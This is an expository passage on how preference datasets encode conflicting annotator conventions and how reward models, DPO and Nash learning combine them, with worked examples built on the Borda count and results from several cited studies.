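In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of a real difference between the MultiPref pools. They used a language model to judge which response in each pair had more of a given trait, such as politeness or length, then checked how often the annotators had chosen that response. Their measure, called strength, multiplies kappa by the share of pairs in which one response clearly has more of the trait, and runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that annotators tended to choose the response with more of the trait, though not necessarily because of it.

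Findeis and colleagues had to adjust kappa because MultiPref stores each pair in a fixed order, and 77% of its preference labels favour the second response. The usual formula uses this imbalance to raise or lower the agreement expected by chance, but the trait-judging model received the responses in random order, so its chance agreement was always 50%. Without the adjustment, the measured preference against concise responses would have been −0.06 instead of −0.29.

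All the annotators favoured similar traits, but not equally strongly. The preference for longer responses measured 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert labels and 0.37 in both samples of crowd labels. The gap for more structured formatting was similar but smaller. Across all the traits, two samples from the same type of annotator never differed by more than 0.02, so the gap in preference for length is unlikely to be due to chance. Crowd workers and experts seem to use much the same criteria but weigh them differently, which is a milder conflict than the one in the medicine example, where Team A's favourite response is Team B's least favourite.

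### Why the model ranking didn't change

Jha found that expert and crowd labels ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order despite the disagreements. The ranking of the six MT-Bench models didn't change either. Reversals in favour of a model partly cancel reversals against it, so its average win rate changes much less than the individual labels do. On MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

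The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. Two neighbouring models swap places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between them, and Jha estimated that this difference in shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Most neighbours were at least 2.5 points apart, but one pair was only 0.8 apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly resampled the items and rebuilt both rankings, at least one model changed position in 28% of the resamples.

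The gaps between models shrink as more models fill the same range of win rates. If the shifts stay the same size and the models are evenly spaced, the chance that at least one model changes position is 86% for ten models and 99.97% for twenty. Models on real leaderboards tend to bunch together, so assuming even spacing probably understates the chance. But the calculation also assumes that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, and Jha had only six models to check it against.

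A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the labels behind it are stable. Jha conjectures that reward models are more affected by unstable labels than rankings are, because they learn from individual labels, but didn't train one. Some random reversals would probably cancel out in a reward model too, since it learns from many similar items, but a consistent difference in what the two pools reward would not.

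### Which humans a model judge agrees with

Developers often justify using a model as a judge by reporting how often it agrees with humans. To test whether models agree more with crowd workers or experts, Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs. All three agreed more often with the crowd workers, by 6.9 percentage points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 5.2 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3.7 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

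These figures include only pairs on which a judge gave the same answer after the two responses swapped places. Jha's main analysis, chosen in advance, included all the pairs. It found smaller differences of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and the confidence interval reached zero for two of the judges. Other choices had larger effects. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of items. When one judge was asked for a bare answer instead of a structured one, it agreed with its earlier verdicts only 47.2% of the time.

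The cause of the lean is unclear. Jha first attributed it to noise in the judges' answers, but withdrew this explanation because the most consistent judges leaned the least. Another possibility is that companies trained these models mostly on labels from paid crowd workers. A third is that models and non-experts both rely on simpler rules of thumb than experts do. Findeis and colleagues suggest this, having found that GPT-4-Turbo favoured long, formatted responses at least as strongly as the crowd did.

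The lean isn't universal, either. In 2024, Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with their two groups on 85 examples. GPT-4 matched the in-house experts on 64% and the outside annotators on 44%. Staff had picked the examples mainly because the groups disagreed on them, not at random, and some of the subjects, such as mathematics, have correct answers that a trained annotator is more likely to find.

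The choice of model also affects the labels. When Oesterling and colleagues had several models label BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset for safety research, each pair of models gave conflicting safety labels on 10–20% of the samples.

### Conflicts between datasets

Most public preference datasets have no items in common, so researchers have to compare the patterns in their labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds these patterns without a list of traits prepared in advance. It has three steps:

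1. A text-embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to express the difference through 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what the responses differ in, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't match the feature well enough.
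3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, were widely shared, but preferences about harmful requests were not. The table shows how many percentage points a response's win rate changes when it has a given feature.

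| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| Tulu 3 mixture, data for training an open model | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 |

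A refusal thus tends to lose on LMArena, while compliance with a harmful request tends to lose in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Movva and colleagues checked the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that voters nearly always chose an unsafe response over a justified refusal. (They later reversed some of these labels to train a safer reward model.)

The method learns a separate set of features for each dataset, so the rows of the table match only roughly. For a closer comparison, Movva and colleagues used a language model to check 10,000 random pairs from each dataset for the same features. Flippant jokes helped a response win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, whereas PRISM's annotators disliked informality more than any other feature compared.

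Predictions based on the features achieved 93% of a reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The list of features therefore leaves out much of what HH-RLHF's annotators rewarded.

Findeis and colleagues found a similar result for tone using a fixed list of 40 traits. PRISM's annotators and LMArena's voters both favoured long, confident and factually correct responses, but PRISM's annotators preferred more polite and less casual language. Refusing had a strength of only −0.05 in the LMArena data that Findeis and colleagues used, but strength includes how often a trait applies, and few pairs contain a refusal. The low figure is therefore compatible with the 31-point fall in win rate found by the other method.

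One response was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 LMArena comparisons, so the strength was only 0.005. Yet the more offensive response won about 87% of those 70. Conflicts over safety can easily disappear in an average across ordinary prompts, even when annotators are very consistent on the few items where the conflict arises.

### Why a difference between datasets may not be a difference in rules

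Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three probability distributions:

P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(label | prompt, two responses)

The bar means "given". People write the prompts, models produce the responses, and annotators choose between the responses. A labelling convention is part of the last factor, the annotators' choice. Between LMArena and HH-RLHF, however, all three factors differ, as do the annotators and their instructions.

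The other factors can create what looks like a rule. In Community Alignment, the dataset built from the five-country preference survey, a response that emphasised environmental sustainability was 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the sustainability advice was usually irrelevant. One user wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or left of politics. If the prompts had been about reducing waste, the same annotators might have chosen the opposite response.

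Two datasets may not be comparable even when their annotators received identical instructions. Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, which often differed in whether they would discuss a topic. Community Alignment used one model and prompted it for four answers with different values. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about attitudes to refusals from PRISM, and much more about attitudes to the content of advice from Community Alignment.

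The refusal conflict probably reflects different rules, at least in part. LMArena users vote on answers to their own prompts, and someone who asks for a violent story is likely to prefer the model that writes it. HH-RLHF's harmlessness annotators judged replies by how harmful they were. But the 31-point and 14-point effects come from different requests and refusals, so we can't combine them to estimate how often the two groups would disagree about the same pair of replies.

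### Different definitions of the same category

One way to isolate the effect of written rules is to have the same annotator label the same items under different guidelines. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did this at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They had GPT-5.4 label 392 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, under six definitions of each category. Four came from published safety taxonomies (OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard 3, MLCommons' AILuminate and NVIDIA's AEGIS). The other two were Cisco's own paragraph-length definition and its "constitution", a detailed rulebook with worked examples. Human annotators who had read the constitution provided a seventh set of labels.

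Any two sets of labels disagreed on 3 to 20 requests per 1,000 for hate speech and 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. Harassment fell in between.

OpenAI's definition of non-violent crime covers "advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts". The AEGIS version also includes confessions to crimes and help with using alcohol or tobacco, so an annotator who read it literally could mark a cocktail recipe as a violation. Harassment isn't a separate category in Llama Guard 3 or AILuminate, so Berlin and Swanda had to assemble a definition from other parts of those taxonomies. Two vendors could mean different things by a "harassment" label, because OpenAI counts hateful content about chess players as harassment, whereas AILuminate permits responses that demean people for their profession.

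Berlin and Swanda attribute the close agreement on hate speech to its clear boundaries, since most definitions refer to protected characteristics such as race or religion. But HarmBench has no hate-speech category, and when few requests qualify under any definition, disagreement is bound to be low. If 10 requests per 1,000 qualified under each of two definitions, with none in common, the definitions would still disagree on only 20 per 1,000. Raw agreement is again a weak measure here, and a test with more hateful content might find a larger gap.

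The mix of requests also affects the figure for non-violent crime. About a quarter of the 392 requests resemble "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", so a single decision on whether piracy counts as a non-violent crime can change the labels on about 255 requests per 1,000. The result shows how far definitions can diverge on a demanding test set, but it doesn't measure how often they would diverge in ordinary use. It also depends on how GPT-5.4 filled the gaps in the short definitions, and another model might fill them differently.

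Annotators who shared a guideline still disagreed. Cisco's constitution lists piracy as a non-violent crime, yet three of the four human annotators didn't flag the request about the movie, and about 100 similar requests had the same result. Berlin and Swanda suspect that the annotators followed their intuition that piracy isn't really a crime. If so, most of the team followed a convention that contradicted its own guideline, and comparing the written rules wouldn't have revealed it.

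## What a single reward score does with two conventions

In the medicine example, the team behind each label is hidden context, so a standard reward model learns only from the pooled labels. Even when no set of scores fits all of them, training produces a definite order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this order follows a voting rule called the Borda count.

### The Borda theorem

Let p(a, b) be the share of pooled labels that favour response a over response b. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over the other responses, or in other words its average chance of beating them. According to the theorem, Bradley–Terry training produces scores for which

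r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b)

The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, that all pairs are equally common, and that the model can give each response any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

The proof looks at the point where training stops. Since each label pushes with a force equal to the predicted probability of the other outcome, the pushes on a cancel when its predicted wins equal its actual wins:

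Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ p(a, b)

Both sums run over the other responses b, and the right-hand side is the Borda sum. Adding ½ to each side, for an imaginary comparison of a with itself, makes the left-hand side a sum over all the responses. This sum is the same increasing function of a's score for every response a, so a response with a higher Borda sum must have a higher score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, traces the equation above to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it in the 1920s. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the connection to hidden context.

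### How the cautious answer overtakes the full one

Suppose the teams first compare only F and C. F wins 60% of the labels, so training scores it higher than C by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The developer then adds the refusal, R, and the teams label all three pairs equally often.

| Response | Share of labels won against the other two | Borda sum | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, full answer | 0.6 against C, 0.6 against R | 1.2 | 1.24 |
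| C, cautious answer | 0.4 against F, 1.0 against R | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| R, refusal | 0.4 against F, 0 against C | 0.4 | 0 |

(We set the lowest score to 0.)

The reward model now ranks C above F, although F wins 60% of their direct comparisons. Its scores imply that an annotator would choose F over C only 42% of the time. No three scores can match all the percentages, because C always beats R while F beats R only 60% of the time, which would put C far above F. Training spreads the error evenly, so each predicted percentage is off by 18 points. The predictions are too low for F over C and for C over R, and too high for F over R.

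Team A's own labels helped to defeat its favourite response, F. Both teams prefer C to R, and this lifted C past F. If Team A's guideline had instead ranked the refusal above the cautious answer, the Borda sums would be 1.2 for F, 1.0 for R and 0.8 for C, and F would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can therefore gain from misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count, though they don't report any case of it. An honest change to a rule about refusals could also change whether the assistant gives parents a dose.

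### The mix of responses affects the ranking

The Borda count depends on which responses annotators compare. Suppose the developer draws both members of each pair at random from a pool of full answers, cautious answers and refusals. In the medicine example, F has the higher Borda count when refusals make up less than a fifth of the pool, and C has the higher count when they make up more. The developer could reverse the ranking by changing the model that writes the candidate responses, without changing either guideline or the 60–40 split between the teams.

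More labels would not help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of annotator and three responses, in which raising one response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. The paper also tests how often this could happen with real differences of opinion, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. It treats the answer options as responses and estimates how much each group of participants valued them. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough. These results suggest that most rankings are stable but a sizeable minority are not, though the percentages may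 not carry over to annotation because they come from survey answers with estimated values, not preference labels.

Paraphrases create the same problem. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, and each version counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates can therefore change the scores of unrelated responses. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer must first choose how to measure similarity.

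### Why this isn't majority rule

F beats each of the other responses by 60 to 40, so it would win under majority rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority verdict before training. This applies majority rule without changing the loss. If every verdict matched the pooled majority, training would rank responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. F would win two contests, C one and R none.

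With few labels per pair, the outcome falls between those of the two rules. To come first, F must win more than two-thirds of the verdicts against C and R. If three annotators drawn at random from the pool label each pair, F wins 65% of the verdicts and C still comes first. With five annotators, F wins 68% and narrowly overtakes C. The number of annotators per pair, an apparently routine quality-control choice, therefore determines which team's favourite gets the highest score.

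The Borda count favours responses that are widely acceptable over those that some annotators love and others reject. Halpern and colleagues note that the winner tends to be a compromise that no group strongly opposes, but that critics complain the rule rewards blandness. In the medicine example, C is arguably a reasonable compromise, since it is Team B's first choice and Team A's second. But a parent who needs the dose tonight gets a referral, even though nobody at the company decided on that outcome.

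### Why this isn't an average of the teams' utilities

Another natural target is average utility, weighted by each team's share of the labels. A utility is a number for how good a team considers a response. The two sets of invented utilities below produce exactly the labels in the medicine example but have different averages.

| Response | Team A | Team B | Average | Team A | Team B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
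| | *Team B cares more* | | | *Team A cares more* | | |
| F | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 9.4 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| R | 0 | 9 | 3.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

On the left, Team A considers a referral almost as good as a dose, while Team B considers giving the dose a serious failure, so C has the highest average. On the right, Team A thinks a referral lets the parent down, while Team B only mildly prefers a referral, so F has the highest average. The labels and the fitted scores are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone.

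The Borda count can differ from majority rule and average utility even when those two agree. In another example from the paper, 60% of annotators value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value response b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values response c at 2. The averages are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and most annotators prefer a to both b and c, and b to c. But b has the highest Borda count (0.60, against 0.57 for a), so training ranks it first.

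The Borda count replaces each team's utilities with ranks, so if Team B puts a response last because it is dangerous, that counts no more than putting it last for a trivial reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes information that matters a great deal to the minority. But they warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

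*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) accepts that a single annotator's choices can reveal how strongly they feel, because people waver over close calls and choose consistently when the difference is large. If we could watch one person make the same comparison many times, we could estimate that person's utilities from the percentages. Pooling labels from different annotators destroys this information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a utility gap of 5 between two responses picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and doubling the gap adds less than one percentage point. A pooled percentage therefore barely distinguishes a strong preference from an overwhelming one. Shirali and colleagues proved that average utility cannot be recovered without information about the annotators, even if their choices vary smoothly with utility.

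### When the scores do match average utility

The scores rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for a broad class of variation, including variation that follows a bell curve. Careless slips and passing moods may nearly meet this condition, which helps explain why reward models work well on tasks where annotators mostly share a standard.

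Using two conventions usually violates the theorem's condition. In the left half of the table, the teams' utilities differ by 1 point for C and by 10 for F. The variation is also not independent, since the rule that lowers F for Team B raises R. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the items where the conventions conflict.

A real reward model also can't set each response's score independently, because the same network has to score every response. As a result, it may not reproduce even the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof for a simple kind of reward model, in which a score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Training such a model can rank two responses the wrong way round even when every annotator prefers the same one, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons get that pair wrong. This can't happen under the Borda count itself,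 which would always keep C above R in the medicine example.

### Reward models trained on two kinds of labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the theorem on an artificial problem where they knew all the utilities. Each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was that number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss either doubled the utility or reduced it to zero, so the average utility still equalled the number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average utility. For example, an alternative at 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as one at 0.4, although its average utility is more than twice as high.

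They then trained reward models on HH-RLHF, the dataset with separate instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on the helpfulness labels, on the harmlessness labels and on both together. They had GPT-3.5 replace the original human labels on a random half of the data with labels that followed the opposite instruction, because otherwise the model could tell from the prompt which instruction applied.

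The safety test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. Another test measured how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on HH-RLHF's helpfulness test set.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on which response was more helpful |
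|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy and achieved a little over half of the possible improvement in safety. It still preferred the harmful response in 47 of the 187 pairs, compared with 7 for the harmlessness model. That is a large loss in safety for a developer who assumed that adding helpfulness labels would leave the safety rules intact.

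Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the failures to the Borda count, since a harmful answer to a jailbreak is often much more "helpful" than a refusal. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it directly, because nobody collected the pooled comparisons needed to calculate Borda counts for the test responses. Label quality may also have played a part. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. All three models learned partly from its labels, however, so this can't easily explain the gaps between them. The test also measured only how reward models scored finished responses, not how an assistant trained on those scores would behave. (The same paper also tried reward models that give a spread of scores, which the next section covers.)

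### Pooling at a larger scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, published in July 2025, gathered a far bigger collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, which almost certainly contains many conventions. In a test on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve a reward model trained on a small starting set. Adding pairs that had passed checks by people and language models steadily improved performance.

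The researchers also tried reversing the preferred response in pairs that the checks had rejected. Adding these pairs raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels evidently contradicted the standard used in the benchmarks. Conflicting conventions or ordinary mistakes could have caused this, and the experiment didn't distinguish between them. The paper acknowledges that a single reward model may fail to capture conflicting preferences, such as different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and may favour certain types of response.

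### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the preference labels themselves. For each label, DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to the assistant's behaviour before this training. The assistant then has an implicit score for each response:

implicit score = β × ln(new probability / old probability)

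A smaller β lets the assistant move further from its starting point. DPO derives an implicit score for each response from the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and puts these scores into the same Bradley–Terry loss. Shirali and colleagues showed that, with enough data, this ratio follows the Borda count, so DPO has the same problem even without a separate reward model.

The starting point still matters because DPO multiplies the model's existing probabilities by a factor. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) describes DPO as a voting rule whose inputs include the original model. To apply its formula to the medicine example, suppose the assistant initially gives F 50% of the time, C 30% and R 20%. With β = 1, ideal DPO training yields 52% F, 42% C and 6% R. C gains the most, but F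 remains the most common answer. With β = 0.1, the result is 93% C and 7% F. The labels are the same in both cases, but the small difference between two scores has a modest effect in the first and almost eliminates Team A's preferred answer in the second. An assistant trained with a reward model and a penalty for straying from its starting point follows the same formula.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for a version of DPO that would recover average utility. If annotators of every type label each pair, a developer can use an adjusted loss and train only on the pairs where they all agree. They tested this on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO on anonymous labels agreed with the average utility on 67.4% of test pairs, and the adjusted method on 71.7%. For reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%.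 Ignoring the differences between annotators therefore lowered agreement by only 4.3 percentage points in both cases in this test.

The adjusted method is limited when conventions conflict. It works because the simulated annotators choose with some randomness, so even those with opposite tastes sometimes agree, more often on the response with the higher average utility. Teams A and B, however, apply their rules without exception, so they never agree on F against C, and the method would have no labels for that pair. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types of annotator, any loss of this direct kind that reliably finds the best assistant must discard all the disagreements. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which requires a record of who gave each label. Knowing only that two labels came from the same person is enough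 for an approximate correction.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues asked how bad the result could be. They define distortion as the highest average utility that any assistant could achieve, divided by what the trained assistant achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and s (β in the paper) sets how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. At s = 5, an annotator with the strongest possible preference follows it 99.3% of the time.

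With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.5 at s = 5. When nothing ties the assistant to its starting point, the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4. These are limits for populations constructed to be as unfavourable as possible, so they don't predict the loss in an ordinary project.

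The guarantee for standard training becomes much weaker when the assistant has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice. The worst distortion then grows at least exponentially with s, and DPO has the same problem. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where annotators mostly compare two responses with a third that the assistant almost never gives. The result of training then depends mostly on how each of the two compares with the third rather than on how they compare with each other, even though the assistant almost always gives one of those two. In the medicine example, this would mean comparing F and C mainly with refusals although the assistant hardly ever refuses. Training would favor C because it always beats a refusal, even if most people would pick F over C. The construction depends on a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the assistant gives.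 Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can do when the two match.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids single scores. It predicts the outcome of each pairwise comparison and looks for an assistant whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival assistant. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the best possible guarantee, about 2.5 at s = 5, regardless of which pairs annotators compare or how close the assistant must stay to its starting point.

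This doesn't make Nash learning a fairer way to combine two conventions. In the medicine example, F beats every alternative by 60 to 40, so with no tie to a starting point Nash learning would always give F, and Team B's rule would disappear. If Team B's objection is stronger, as in the left half of the utility table, F has an average utility of 6.0 and C has 9.4, so the Borda count makes the better choice. Holliday and colleagues also found that ideal DPO gives the same result whichever of two batches of labels a developer trains on first, but Nash learning may not. A developer who trains on Team A's labels and then Team B's could end up with a different assistant than if the order were reversed.

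## Models that represent both conventions at once

A model can represent both conventions by keeping two possible answers for the same input instead of settling on one compromise. A reward model can do this by predicting a range of scores for a response, with a wider range where annotators would disagree. A text generator, such as an AI assistant, can sometimes follow one convention and sometimes the other, so two parents who ask the same question about fever medicine may get different replies.

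### Whether ordinary scores reveal a dispute

A Bradley–Terry reward model can give a contested pair a probability far from 50%, so a developer who looks for contested pairs only near 50% can miss some. In the medicine example, the fitted scores imply that annotators choose F over R 78% of the time and C over R 82% of the time, although the teams split 60–40 on the first pair and agree completely on the second.

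Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; first released in October 2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences* on real labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They also published the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, which had been public only in combined form. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

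The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Group | Causes (share in MultiPref / HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings (20% / 22%) |
| Style | Length (38% / 44%), format (20% / 32%), artistic taste (14% / 22%), technical level (10% / 10%) |
| Refusals | Safety (16% / 0%), the model's abilities (4% / 4%), complying or refusing (5% / 4%), two kinds of refusal (20% / 0%) |
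| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts (14% / 24%) |

Most of these disagreements are differences of taste or interpretation, not conflicts between two teams' rules. But in either case, a reward model receives opposite labels for the same pair of responses.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a small gap between two scores was a sign of a dispute. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label, so their gaps were, if anything, slightly wider on contested pairs.

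A small gap is hard to interpret because it can also mean that everyone considers the responses equally good. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels gave the response it ranked higher an average probability of 79% when annotators agreed on a winner and 66% when they agreed on a tie. Language models used as judges had a similar problem. One judge picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, about as often as on pairs where they agreed on a winner (73.1%).

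### A mean and a spread for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning in 2023 as a way for a reward model to represent hidden context that was never recorded.

1. The network reads a prompt and a response and produces two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They describe a bell curve of the utilities that different annotators, or the same annotators under different instructions, might give the response.
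2. To predict a comparison, the model treats each response's utility as a random draw from its own curve. The chance that a's draw is higher than b's is

   P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

   where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.
3. The loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, as in ordinary training.

If a's mean is 1 point higher than b's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%. When the labels split 60–40 in a's favour, the average loss is 1.07 with the smaller standard deviations and 0.68 with the larger ones, so training favours the larger ones.

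This extra freedom lets the model fit the medicine example, which no three single scores could fit. If C has a mean of 1 and R a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and F has a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 20, the model predicts that F beats C 59% of the time, F beats R 61% of the time, and C almost always beats R. The actual figures are 60%, 60% and 100%. F's spread is so large because F ranks either first or last, depending on the team.

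For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden context with a version of r², the statistic for explained variance:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

Var(μ) is how much the means vary from one response to another. An r² of 1 means that the text of the prompt and response accounts for all the variation in utility, and a low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of it. On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for a model trained on helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained on harmlessness labels and 0.53 for one trained on both. When the two sets of labels were combined, the text therefore left nearly half of the variation unexplained, and the model detected this without being told which instruction applied to which label.

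The same r² can mean different things in different methods, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a categorical version, which replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utilities. Its r² values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A value of 0.53 came from the combined labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. A developer can therefore compare datasets within one version but can't set a general threshold for "too much" hidden context.

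Zhang and colleagues found that the original bell-curve method picked the preferred response only 53% of the time on MultiPref, compared with about 65% for ordinary reward models. They changed the training to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to allow for annotators judging similar responses alike. This raised accuracy to 66% and the AUROC for finding contested pairs from 0.55 to 0.62. A model that predicted the full range of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings reached an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both models clearly improve on ordinary scores, but a developer who relied on them would still miss many disputes.

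### Scoring by the low end of the spread

A developer can use the spread to make an assistant more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 0.01 quantile, the value that a response's utility should exceed 99% of the time, instead of by the mean. They applied this to their 187 jailbreak pairs. The ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label had preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of those pairs.

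| Model trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on which response was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread made the models slightly less safe unless the ranking used that spread. Ranking by the low quantile reduced the number of pairs in which the categorical model scored the harmful response higher from 60 to 25, without reducing helpfulness. One jailbreak prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The bell-curve model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal but also a much wider spread, so the refusal ranked higher on the low quantile.

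The method isn't neutral between conventions, though. In the medicine example, the 0.01 quantile is about 0.8 for C, −0.2 for R and −41 for F, which gives exactly Team B's ranking even though Team B supplied only 40% of the labels. A low quantile favours whichever team objects to a response, for whatever reason. Using one made the model safer on jailbreaks because the disputed responses there were harmful. If one vendor's guideline had classed every refusal as a serious failure, the same method would have penalised refusals.

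### Adding anchors

Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. A gap of 1 with standard deviations of 2 predicts the same 64% as a gap of 0.25 with standard deviations of 0.5. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number never changes a prediction, so a developer can't compare raw spreads from two separately trained models. This rescaling doesn't change r² or the low-quantile ranking either. A single pair also can't show which response is contested, so the network has to learn this from similar responses elsewhere in the data.

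Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual responses. One records whether the response is above a low quality threshold, τ₁, and the other whether it is above a high one, τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of "yes", and z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve with those shares below them, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has a mean and a standard deviation of about 1. In a simulation with known true values, the anchors allowed the model to recover both the mean and the standard deviation.

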